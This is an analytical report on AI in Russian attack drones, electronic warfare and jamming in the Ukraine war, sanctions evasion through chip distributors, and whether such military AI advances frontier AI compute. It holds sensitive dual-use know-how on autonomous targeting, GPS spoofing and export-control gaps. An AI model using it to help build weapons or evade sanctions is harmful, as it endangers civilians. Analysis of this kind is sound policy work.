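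Stored pictures of the terrain can correct this drift. Kohanets explains in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* that the V2U compares its live camera view with photographs loaded before the flight. A match gives the drone's position. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s with far weaker computers. It mainly requires storage and short bursts of calculation. A greyscale image of a strip of land 100 kilometres long and 10 wide, at one metre per pixel, fills only about a gigabyte. Snow, darkness, smoke, a featureless field, or shelling that has changed the ground since the pictures were taken can all prevent a match.

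Near the target, a neural network looks for objects such as vehicles or gas tanks. It marks the parts of the image that resemble one and gives each a score. A small published network for general image recognition has about three million parameters and needs roughly 9 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, that comes to:

**9 × 10⁹ × 30 = 2.7 × 10¹¹ operations a second**

This is less than 1% of a Jetson Orin Nano's rated computing power. Larger networks recognise more and make fewer mistakes, and even one ten times the size would run easily on it.

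Finally, the drone has to stay on its target. A pilot usually picks the target, then a tracking program finds the same patch in each new image and steers towards it, so the attack can continue if the radio link fails. Tracking is the main use of machine vision in the war so far. It takes less computation than recognition, but it must be fast, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second.

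Engineers train the network beforehand on other computers, which requires many labelled pictures from the front. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, argues that Russia will have to build a shared system for storing and analysing such data, as Ukraine has been doing for years with its Delta software. Russian drone makers may therefore lack good training data more than they lack computing power.

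### A Jetson beside an H100

Nvidia advertises Jetson speeds twice as high as those in the next table because it assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations. The table leaves out this assumption for all three products.

| | Jetson Orin Nano | Jetson Orin NX 16GB | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second | 33 trillion | 50 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Memory | 8 GB | 16 GB | 80 GB |
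| Memory speed | 102 GB/s | 102 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Power | 7–25 watts | 10–25 watts | Up to 700 watts |
| Approximate price | $249 | $700 | $30,000 |

The $249 price is for the developer kit, and iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the same price for the V2U's module. An H100 does about 60 times as much arithmetic as an Orin Nano, but it would be useless in a small drone. A battery that runs an Orin Nano for an hour would run an H100 at full power for about two minutes.

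### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts think no person chose its final target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation. Operators apparently sent the drone towards the petrol station and left it to find something there to hit, such as a propane tank.

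The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the half-dozen in the group sent no radio signals. The same could be true of drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so the software is stronger evidence. The drones' makers had not encrypted the Jetsons, so investigators could look at the stored terrain images and at code that, they said, listed the types of object the drone should attack.

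The public cannot check some of this evidence. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules were Jetson Orins, but the *New York Times* article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three civilians. The only description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. Jackson notes that the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence that the report was false but declined to rate it because Russian forces had not confirmed it. Autonomous targeting remains the most likely explanation, because the missing antennas, the radio silence and the stored images all point to it.

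The drone missed its target when it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Other drones in the attack failed to explode. The deaths are evidence that Russia is willing to use such drones over a city, but not that the drones are accurate.

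### How well autonomous guidance works

The most widely quoted hit rates come from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need six or seven ordinary drones per hit, but only one or two autonomous ones. Such figures probably come from developers and military units with an interest in promoting the technology, and no controlled test is public.

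What armies bought suggests that the benefit was smaller or less reliable. By Bondar's account, Ukraine acquired about 10,000 drones with AI in 2024, when it made nearly two million drones in all. That is a share of 0.5%. Price was probably one reason. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or some $1,500 each, which is several times the price of a simple attack drone. But if a kit really cut the number of drones per hit to a fifth, a $1,500 kit on a $500 drone would still save money:

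**$500 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $3,300 per hit without the kit**

**$2,000 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $2,700 per hit with it**

The saving is modest even at the best reported hit rates, and it disappears if the kit raises the hit rate only to 50%. A commander who is short of pilots or wants to hit an expensive target might still find the kit worthwhile.

No comparable share is available for Russia. Sokolov cites an industry source who told the state news agency TASS in August 2025 that all new drone models in the combat zone could lock onto targets automatically. The Russian drone industry benefits from such claims, and "all new models" could be a small fraction of the drones in use. Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, which relies heavily on Ukrainian officials and developers, found in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale. More than a year later, Meduza still described machine vision as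 widespread only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

The best figure for Russian use comes from a Ukrainian radio expert, who reported in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 Jetson-equipped drones a day, in test groups of two to six. The drones described closely resemble the V2U. This was a serious trial but a very small share of drone use at the time, when both armies were using thousands of small drones a day.

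Early versions often failed. Combat footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told reporters in May 2025 that it was still "raw". It worked normally on long-range fixed-wing drones, but the small drones at the front lost moving targets and could not recognise anything at 500 metres.

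A better chip would not fix that last problem. If a camera has a 90-degree view and images 640 pixels wide, it sees a kilometre-wide scene from 500 metres away. A vehicle four metres long then covers:

**4 ÷ 1,000 × 640 ≈ 2.6 pixels**

No network can reliably distinguish a tank from a shed in three pixels. The drone needs a sharper camera or a narrower field of view, or it has to fly closer, which leaves less time to correct its course.

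Russia and Ukraine both turned instead to fibre-optic drones, a simpler answer to jamming. Each drone unrolls a hair-thin cable as it flies and sends video and receives commands through it, so jammers cannot break the link. It needs no AI chip and keeps an experienced pilot in control to the end. Russia began to use these drones widely in mid-2024, and in 2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up. The cable adds weight, can snag and commonly limits flights to a few tens of kilometres. Autonomous navigation is therefore more valuable for longer flights, which may be why Russia has kept testing it on the Molniya, the V2U and the Shahed.

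### Why edge modules are hard to keep out

Russia would need few of these parts, and they cost little. At 50 drones a day, a whole year's supply of $249 kits would cost:

**50 × 365 × $249 ≈ $4.5 million**

That is about a fifth of the yearly average in Yle's count of Nvidia goods reaching Russia, and the kits would fit in one shipping container. A trader can also mail a few at a time, which is impossible with complete H100 servers.

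Nvidia calls the Jetson Orin a consumer product for students, developers and start-ups, and says many resellers sell used ones. A factory that builds warehouse robots may have good reason to order thousands, so a large order isn't suspicious in itself. Nvidia also sells modules to companies that build them into finished computers, as Leetop did with the one in the V2U. The original seller may then be several companies away from the final buyer. The *New York Times* found that the Nvidia computer in a recovered drone sat on a circuit board marked "Made in China".

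A European manufacturer described the same difficulty to CAR after investigators found one of its relays in a North Korean missile. It said it makes the relay in huge quantities without serial numbers, sells it through several distributors and cannot track it after that. In another case, a European company had legally exported components to a distributor in Hong Kong. CAR traced one of these components to a Chinese wholesaler that had taken part in trade fairs with North Korean firms since at least 2009.

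To focus checks on the right goods, the G7 countries and the EU keep a list of 50 customs codes for parts that Russian weapons need. The list covers more than 90% of the components that CAR compared with it, but the parts kept arriving. Distributors may be a better point of control than manufacturers, because CAR traced hundreds of supply chains and often found the same few large distributors. Closer checks on distributors could raise prices and cause delays, but a drone programme that needs 50 modules a day could tolerate both fairly easily.

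Russia could also replace the Jetson with a weaker processor, such as the RK3588 from the Chinese company Rockchip. The RK3588 performs about 6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of an Orin Nano's speed but still some 20 times what the small recognition network needs. Engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, which might take months, and they would probably lose some speed. Russian developers already rely increasingly on Chinese parts to put AI into drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025).

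Some Russian suppliers resist switching to Chinese chips. Charter 97's *Western Chip Sanctions Hit Russia's Military* (2025) relays a German newspaper's account of leaked papers from NPO VS, a company that makes computing equipment for the Russian army. The company's managers rejected Chinese chips because switching would only replace one "potentially hostile country" with another. They were able to refuse while Western chips were still arriving through intermediaries.

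Russian substitutes are further off. In one Kh-69 cruise missile from 2024, 90% of the components made in 2023 were Russian, up from 29% of those made in 2021. This is a success for import substitution, but the evidence comes from a single missile, and many of the Russian parts were simple ones such as transistors and voltage regulators. In CAR's wider sample of Russian drones, only about 7% of components were Russian. Jetson-class processors are much harder to make than transistors, and Russia has no factory that could produce them.

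## What field reports show about AI in electronic warfare

In electronic warfare, each side tries to find, block or imitate the other's radio and satellite signals while protecting its own. Jamming is the main reason Russia and Ukraine want drones that can steer by camera. Officials and media in Russia and Iran say AI has also improved their countries' jamming equipment. That is plausible, because the neural networks involved are tiny, but the gains outsiders can document came mostly from antennas, transmitters and practice.

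### Finding, blocking and imitating signals

Any radio that transmits can give away its position. Two receivers some distance apart each measure the direction the signal comes from, and the transmitter is where lines drawn in those two directions cross. An army can then shell the transmitter, listen to it or jam it.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that the receiver is using, which drowns out the real signal. Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and radio power falls with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometres from a drone is 1,000 times closer. Watt for watt, and with similar antennas, its signal is stronger by a factor of:

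**(20,000 ÷ 20)² = 1,000,000**

A spoofer imitates satellite signals, so the receiver calculates a false position. Ukraine's Lima system both jams and spoofs, as Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* explains. A weapon that loses the satellite signal can fall back on its motion sensors, but drifts around two kilometres for every 100 it flies. One that follows a false signal may go much further off course.

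Data from a Starlink terminal in Iran show how to tell jamming from spoofing. In January 2026, during protests and an internet blackout, the terminal had a valid lock on 18 navigation satellites but rejected their signals, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026). A jammed receiver would have found few satellites or none, so spoofing is the better explanation. The terminal lost 20% to 22% of its data packets, compared with less than 1% normally. This evidence is unusually direct, though it comes from one terminal over 24 minutes.

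### What works without AI

The simplest defences against jamming are to transmit with more power or to change frequency often, in a secret order programmed into both radios. Weapons that rely on satellites can use a controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA), made up of several small antennas called elements. A signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, depending on the direction it comes from. The receiver combines the elements' outputs so that signals from a jammer's direction cancel out. In the textbook case, *n* elements can cancel jammers in *n* − 1 directions, so four elements can handle three jammers and 16 can handle 15. Engineers have known how to do this for decades, and it needs no trained neural network.

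Russia's best-known new jammer also depends on power and antennas. Volna Kupol Garant is a set of trailers with dishes that point at passing Starlink satellites. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that each system costs about $1.5 million and that, according to a Ukrainian specialist, a system with eight dishes could disrupt terminals across about 20 square kilometres. Covering 1,000 square kilometres would therefore take 50 systems and $75 million. The jammer's strong signal also makes it easy to find and attack. Russian state media say that dozens of systems could make Starlink collapse temporarily, but Western and Ukrainian analysts doubt this, and some doubt that the jammer affects the satellites at all. The analysts do accept that it has worked on parts of the front.

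### How a signal classifier works

AI could help an army work out, before jamming, which of the signals around it belong to the enemy and what each one is for. Suppose a receiver records 20 million numbers a second. A computer takes a thousandth of a second of the recording, cuts it into 78 slices of 256 numbers, and calculates how much power each slice has at each frequency. These results, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, a picture of the power at each frequency over time. A video link might appear as a broad band, and a remote-control signal that changes frequency as scattered dashes.

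A small neural network, much like those that recognise vehicles in photographs, then gives the picture a score for each type of signal it was trained to recognise. Some networks work from the raw numbers instead of the picture. The software shows the most likely label to an operator or uses it to choose a response. A jammer that spreads 100 watts over 100 megahertz puts only one watt on each megahertz. If the enemy's link is known to occupy a single megahertz, the jammer can put all 100 watts there. A simple detector can find a busy frequency without AI, but a classifier may also show whether the signal is worth jamming or comes from a friendly drone.

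These networks can be very small. *A Lightweight Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) describes one with 27,000 parameters, which fill about 108 kilobytes at four bytes each. Even a small network for general image recognition has about a hundred times as many parameters. The signal network's average accuracy in identifying how signals carried their data was 61% to 64% on three standard collections of recordings. An ordinary gaming card could train a network of this size, and a cheap processor in the field could run it.

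Accuracy depends heavily on noise. Engineers measure signal strength relative to noise in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equal, at 10 dB the signal is ten times stronger, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times stronger. The next table shows results from *G-AMC* (2026), which classifies communication signals, and from the best model in *AIMC-Spec* (2026), a benchmark of radar pulses. The two tests use different signals, so the table shows how noise affects accuracy but not which method is better.

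| Signal relative to noise | G-AMC | Best model in AIMC-Spec |
|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 9% | not listed |
| −6 dB | 23% | 57% |
| 0 dB | 45% | 71% |
| +6 dB | 72% | 74% |
| +20 dB | 83% | not listed |

Doubling the distance to a transmitter cuts the received signal power to a quarter, a drop of about 6 dB. A G-AMC receiver that is right 72% of the time would therefore be right only 45% of the time at twice the distance. Jamming also adds noise, so classifiers tend to do worst where jamming is heaviest.

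Averages can hide this problem. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) reports 66.1% accuracy overall and 43.4% in the noisier half of its test. If both halves contained equal numbers of recordings, accuracy in the clearer half was:

**2 × 66.1% − 43.4% ≈ 89%**

Narrowing the task improves accuracy. When the radar models had to distinguish only frequency-modulated signals, the best one scored between 81% and 91% over the same range of noise. An army that expects a few known kinds of radio can therefore exceed the general figures. It can also take a majority vote over several recordings of a signal. Five recordings would raise accuracy from 72% to about 86% if the errors were independent, but they usually aren't, because a network tends to confuse the same signals repeatedly.

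Unfamiliar signals are a harder problem, and the accuracy figures above do not measure it. A basic classifier can assign only the labels it learned in training, so it will mislabel a new radio as a known one unless its designers gave it a way to reject unknown signals. Hills and buildings also distort familiar signals. The last of these methods switches between up to five specialised models according to signal quality, which helps in changing conditions but doesn't enable the system to identify new equipment. To add new equipment, someone has to record its signal, label it and retrain the network, which takes specialists and access to the front but very little computing power.

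### What is known about AI jammers

Russian media have credited AI with running jammers since at least 2023. That October, www1.ru described the RB-109A Bylina, a command system on five trucks, as "controlled by artificial intelligence". It supposedly finds and classifies targets, chooses how to jam them and sends orders to dozens of other stations. No one has publicly confirmed that it contains a trained network. A list of rules could do much the same job by matching each known type of radio to a suitable jammer.

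The Russian military rates its own AI for images, sensors and signals at six to nine on a nine-step scale of technical maturity, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Six roughly means a prototype that has worked in realistic conditions, and nine means a system proven in use. But the rating covers several technologies, and the best evidence for it comes from image recognition in drones. CSIS adds that public information is a limited basis for judging how much AI Russia has deployed in its command systems.

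Its researchers also describe a much simpler remedy for Russian units' regular jamming of their own side's drones. A newer version of the Groza fire-control software lets units reserve frequencies and plan flights around each other. Russia would presumably have less need for this if it had automatic classifiers that reliably recognised friendly signals. This at least suggests that such classifiers are not yet common.

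American officials make broader claims. *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), from the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), lists electronic warfare among Russia's uses of AI and says that Iran's Revolutionary Guards have built AI into their electronic warfare platforms. It names no jammer in either case, so outsiders can't check either claim against a particular machine.

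Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s closest ally says its new AI military system can detect drones* (2026) reports that the Belarusian state company KB Radar was finishing "Ross", an AI-driven network that would combine radio monitoring, jamming and defence against drones. The information comes from the country's state arms committee, and Ross had no combat record because it was still in development in June 2026.

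There is somewhat better evidence that Russia uses AI to avoid jamming. In April 2026 a Ukrainian air force colonel, Yuriy Cherevashenko, said that Russia was using AI to generate new flight plans for its drones. He also described Shaheds that relay signals for one another to get past Ukrainian jamming, though such a relay needs no AI. Euromaidan Press points out that jamming the link between pilot and drone doesn't stop drones that can attack without a pilot. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes the autonomy that Russia developed under sustained jamming as narrow, applied AI rather than a frontier breakthrough.

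Iranian officials have made bold claims with little evidence. One said that the Cobra V8, a jammer unveiled in 2023, could recognise individual F-35 fighters by their emissions. Defence Security Asia treats the claim as unproven in operations. Distinguishing two aircraft of the same model is much harder than recognising a type of signal, because their emissions differ only slightly. In December 2025 Iran unveiled another jammer, the Sayad-4, but state television showed only a replica, citing security (Tabnak's *Iran unveils new electronic warfare system "Sayad-4"* (2025)).

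*AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a study by the American security company Recorded Future, found no independent confirmation that Iran had used AI on the battlefield in its war with the United States and Israel that year. Between 28 February and 1 June, no published examination of a downed Iranian drone identified AI parts. Iran advertises its Arash-2 drone as combining AI navigation with a seeker that homes in on enemy radio signals. The seeker may well exist, since missiles have homed in on radars since the 1960s, but no outside source has confirmed the AI or the drone's alleged strike on Ben Gurion Airport.

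On North Korea, the US Army study found only that the country had observed how others use drones and electronic warfare in Ukraine. North Korea has jammed satellite navigation near the South Korean border for more than a decade, which it could do with ordinary transmitters.

A shortage of AI chips is probably not holding these countries back. The United States has enough chips for such small networks, yet Karen Haigh, a specialist in AI for electronic warfare, warned in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026) that institutional barriers were slowing adoption there too.

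### The contest over satellite antennas

The best-documented recent contest is between Russian antennas, mostly of the Kometa series, and Ukraine's Lima jammers.

| Date | Russian change | Ukrainian response |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Eight-channel antennas on glide bombs | Eightfold jamming coverage |
| Early 2025 | Upgraded Kometa antennas defeat earlier Limas | Lima Quant, after about three months |
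| June 2025 | 16 elements on Iskander-K cruise missiles, up from four | By April 2026, an official says Lima can suppress 16- and 32-channel antennas |

*To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer*, published by Trench Art, describes how Night Watch, the Ukrainian unit that operates the Lima jammer, increased its jamming when Russia added channels to its Kometa antenna. A year later, an upgraded Kometa made existing Ukrainian systems ineffective, according to Politico's *Ukraine’s latest defense against Russian missiles*. Engineers then spent three months developing Lima Quant, which combined ordinary spoofing with new high-frequency signals meant to confuse the antenna.

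Meanwhile, Russia fitted the better antennas to more weapons. Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Equipping Aerial Bombs with 12-Channel Kometa Antennas* reports a 12-channel antenna on a glide-bomb kit made in April 2025. By June the Iskander-K had a 16-element antenna (NV's *Russian cruise missiles now more resistant to jamming* (2025)). That missile navigates mainly by terrain, so losing satellite signals would affect it less than most missiles.

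In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*, Night Watch's commander, known as Alkhimyk ("the Alchemist"), said Ukraine used to jam a missile's antenna by using more transmitters than the antenna had elements. Chinese developers then built mathematical models that defeated this approach and sold them to Russia. He said Lima's engineers later found a way to stop the antenna from recognising where the false signal came from. They also learned to load incorrect satellite data into the missile's receiver, which kept it from working properly long after the missile left the jammed area.

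Neither the Kyiv Independent nor the Kyiv Post credits AI with any of these steps. Russia added antenna elements and improved its signal processing, while Ukraine introduced new signals, added transmitters and closely studied where weapons fell. Engineers could explain every published step without AI, but some of the software could contain a trained neural network that nobody has mentioned, so AI's share of the gain is unknown.

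Lima also works partly because designers made satellite navigation the default in the weapons Alkhimyk targets. These weapons can often navigate by motion sensors or by sight, but they use satellites when a signal is available. A drone with a good camera system may therefore still follow a convincing false signal, unless its software checks the satellite position against the camera's view.

Alkhimyk says that Lima diverted 58 of 59 Kinzhal ballistic missiles, and Maksym Skoretsky, head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, confirmed the figure. The developer dates this to between the summer of 2025 and April 2026. The air force had counted only 86 Kinzhal launches in the four years to 24 February 2026. Both figures can be right only if Russia fired a very large share of its Kinzhals after the summer of 2025, but the air force had recorded a sharp fall in such attacks. The figure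 of 58 therefore seems too high, unless the two counts use different definitions.

Diverting a missile is also less useful than destroying it because, as Skoretsky himself points out, jammed weapons still come down somewhere and do damage. Price may be Lima's main advantage. At $68,000 each, the 30 to 100 units needed for a large city cost between $2 million and $7 million, about as much as one or two Patriot interceptors.

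Russia has kept trying other methods. In May 2026 it was mounting jammers on Shaheds to protect them from interceptor drones, though a Ukrainian official declined to call this a "super innovation" (Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026)). According to the US Army study, any battlefield advantage from AI is likely to be short-lived because opponents copy and counter it so quickly. The antenna contest suggests that advantages gained without AI are short-lived too.

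### Who shares jamming know-how

China's help to Russia is the most specific case, and it includes hardware as well as the mathematical models. Militarnyi's *Does Russia have another manufacturer of "Kometa"?* describes a Chinese anti-jamming antenna found on a Shahed in March 2025. A Ukrainian intelligence official cited by the Institute for the Study of War also listed antenna systems among the Chinese parts that reach Russian drone makers. A recovered antenna is strong evidence of supply, but it doesn't prove that the Chinese government approved the sale. The account of the mathematical models comes only from the Ukrainian side.

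Russia has probably given Iran complete jammers. ISW's *Iran Update, September 18, 2025* (2025) cites satellite images from January 2024 of a Russian Krasukha-4 at the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The evidence for a second system, the long-range Murmansk-BN, is weaker because the reports come from an Israeli television channel and a Telegram channel. It is less clear whether Iran learned to build its own jammers. *Iran could be blocking Starlink during internet blackout* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes a nonproliferation institute that thought Iran might have copied the Krasukha-4 but had "no hard evidence".

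Reports on the disruption of Starlink in January 2026 also disagree about where the equipment came from. Alp Toker of the internet monitor NetBlocks said the pattern resembled Russian jamming in Ukraine. A researcher quoted in IranWire's *Iran Disables Musk’s Starlink Internet Network* suggested the equipment came from Russia or China, unless Iran had developed it itself. *Digital Iron Curtain* (O’Neil, 2026) attributes the disruption to Chinese technology, while according to The Space Review, Iran probably uses equipment from both countries. Similar effects are weak evidence of a common source, because anyone who jams the same terminals on the same frequencies will get similar results.

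China also supplies Iran with satellite navigation. Aris (2026), in *Is the CRINK alliance helping to arm Iran?*, writes that Iran switched from the American GPS to China's BeiDou after its 2025 war with Israel, and that this effectively countered Israeli jamming. The switch would help against a jammer aimed only at GPS. But one of BeiDou's civilian signals uses the same frequency as the main civilian GPS signal, and an opponent can jam BeiDou's other frequencies too.

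Iran has passed on some knowledge as well. Aris reports that a newer version of the Shahed-136 has an Iranian-made, eight-channel receiver called Nasir that resists jamming. Russia has since offered help in return, proposing during the 2026 war to supply Iran with "unjammable" drones and training, according to a confidential document that *The Economist* described and Recorded Future cites. The drones used fibre-optic cables or Starlink terminals, so most of their resistance to jamming would come from the type of link, not from AI.

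North Korea has received equipment and possibly some expertise from Russia. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) says Russia "is believed" to have delivered jammers by cargo aircraft since November 2024 and to have passed on operational knowledge. It says more definitely that Russia transferred a Pantsir air defence vehicle. *Russia Supports North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Programmes*, from the Polish research institute PISM, describes such electronic warfare deliveries as "ongoing or planned". North Korean soldiers who fought in Kursk may have learned more about jamming there than from manuals.

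None of these cases includes a documented transfer of a trained signal classifier or the recordings needed to train one. Recordings would be especially valuable because they contain real enemy signals, and a state could copy them onto a disk. But Russia has a reason to keep its recordings secret, since they would show a partner how well it can intercept signals. T2COM's *U.S. Adversaries Deepening Defense-Industrial Integration, Dual-Use Technology Transfers* (2026) finds that distrust over intellectual property still limits cooperation among the four states.

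### Why the reports cannot isolate AI

*Adapting To The Spectrum*, a US Air University study by Mendenhall et al., calls Russian electronic warfare one of the "most consequential yet understudied" challenges to NATO. It is understudied partly because the equipment is rarely captured, since jammers, unlike attack drones, usually stay behind their own lines. Ukraine captured part of a Krasukha-4 near Kyiv in March 2022, but that does not show what software newer Russian jammers run. Armies also keep their lists of known signals secret, because an enemy that learned what was on a list could change its radios.

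Most public claims come from people with something to gain. Russian state media want Starlink to look vulnerable, Iran wants American pilots to feel watched, and Lima's makers want orders. Even honest soldiers can misread what they see, because jamming, a hill or a broken antenna can each cut a drone's link, and the drone's video may not show the cause.

Measuring AI's contribution would require running the same jammer against the same radios with its classifier on and then off, at several distances and noise levels. Russia, Iran and North Korea have published no such test. Instead, field reports compare whole systems, often after both sides have changed their antennas, software and tactics at once.

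## Whether tactical gains produce frontier capability: technical comparison

The neural networks that steer drones and sort radio signals are small enough to train on a gaming graphics card. Building them could still bring a state closer to frontier AI if the same people, data, code or hardware also made its general models measurably better. That improvement is called "transfer" here.

The cleanest test of whether military data improves general models would be to train two copies of a model, one with drone footage and one without, and compare them on tasks unrelated to drones. To test whether skills transfer, an investigator could look for engineers who moved from weapons work to a language-model team, and for something the team could do only after they joined. Improvement in a country's drones and chatbots in the same year wouldn't show that one helped the other, since both can benefit from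 the same smuggled chips or published research. No such test is public for Russia, Iran or North Korea, so the evidence has to come from comparisons of scale and from experiments on other models.

### The computing behind a detector

Suppose a drone maker wants a network that recognises vehicles and needs 10¹¹ FLOP to process one image. That is about ten times as much as a small published network uses. Training takes roughly three times as much per image, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to adjust it. With a million labelled images and 300 passes through them, the total is:

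**10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ × 300 = 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP**

One H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak would finish in under three days, and an RTX 5090 gaming card in about two weeks. The working figure for a frontier training run is 10²⁷ FLOP, so the ratio is:

**10²⁷ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 11 million**

A laboratory that trained one such detector every day for ten years would do about 0.03% of the computation in a single frontier run. Even if the estimate for each detector is a thousand times too low, because the real network is bigger or most attempts fail, one frontier run would still use as much computation as training 11,000 detectors. Signal classifiers need even less computation than detectors.

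Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a minority of the computing that AI companies use for research and development. A state with only enough chips for one frontier training run would therefore still have too few for the research and development a frontier model requires. Drone laboratories also discard most of their experiments, so including research may not much change the ratio of frontier to drone computing.

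Some military AI could use much more computing than a detector. For example, an army might train software to command groups of drones by having it fight millions of simulated battles. The nearest public examples are game-playing systems. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. A thousand H100s could do that in a few days, so Russia could probably carry out a project of this size. The project would still use only about 1/9,000 of the computing of a frontier run, and AlphaStar's training did not give it any ability to write text.

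### Why thousands of edge modules are not a cluster

At 50 drones a day, Russia would use 18,250 Jetson modules in a year. If they were all Orin Nanos, their combined speed on paper would be:

**18,250 × 33 × 10¹² ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 304 H100s**

Buying this much computing power as Jetsons would cost $4.5 million at the developer kit price, compared with about $9 million for 304 H100s. However, it would be difficult to get the Jetsons to work together on one model.

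| | Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | 102 GB/s | 205 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Fast link to other chips or network port, each way | 0.125 GB/s | 1.25 GB/s | 450 GB/s |

The Jetson figures come from Nvidia's specifications, which list one-gigabit Ethernet for the small module and ten-gigabit for the large one. The H100's 450 GB/s is the rate in one direction, half of the 900 GB/s that Nvidia's datasheet lists for both directions combined.

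Memory is the first obstacle. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold the parameter and the numbers used to adjust it. A model with GigaChat 4's 708 billion parameters would therefore need about 11.3 terabytes, not counting working data. That would fill the memory of 142 H100s or more than 1,400 Orin Nanos.

The modules would then spend nearly all their time waiting for each other. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen if computers on ordinary home connections, sending 60 megabits a second, trained a model the size of DeepSeek V3 in the simplest way. After every batch of text, each computer would have to exchange adjustments for all 671 billion parameters. One exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years. An Orin Nano's network port is about 17 times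 faster, so one exchange would take:

**2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 43,000 seconds**

Each exchange would take 12 hours, so a run with 235,000 exchanges would last about 320 years. The calculation also generously assumes that every module could hold the whole model.

Most of the modules would not be available anyway. A Jetson in an attack drone usually has one flight before it is destroyed.

### Training over slow links

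Engineers have become much better at training over slow links, which weakens the argument from link speed. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by 330 contributor machines, most with consumer graphics cards. The team split the model into seven stages, so that no machine had to hold all of it, and compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold. Machines working on the same stage averaged only a small part of their weights at a time, in the background. The run took 40 days and continued even though machines left 607 times. It was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster, and the final model was nearly as good as one trained in a single place.

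*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested a method that divides a long text among eight A100s. Without compression, the method ran more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit internet links than on a 100-gigabit network, and training an 800-million-parameter model would have taken over 150 days. The model trained over the slow links with compression was as good as the one trained on the fast network.

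In a larger project, *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model. Each participant trained a full copy for 30 steps, then shared a summary of the changes, compressed by a factor of 146. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. But the organisers expected every participant to have at least eight B200s, which are more powerful than H100s. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) points out that most decentralised methods need chips with a lot of memory because each machine trains the whole model. Its method spreads the model's experts across machines, but still used sixteen 48-gigabyte cards to train a 2-billion-parameter model.

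None of these runs used edge modules, and all were small. The *Agora* model took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³, roughly 1/39,000 and 1/2,100 of a frontier run. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that decentralised runs were growing twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that anyone will pool enough computing power this decade.

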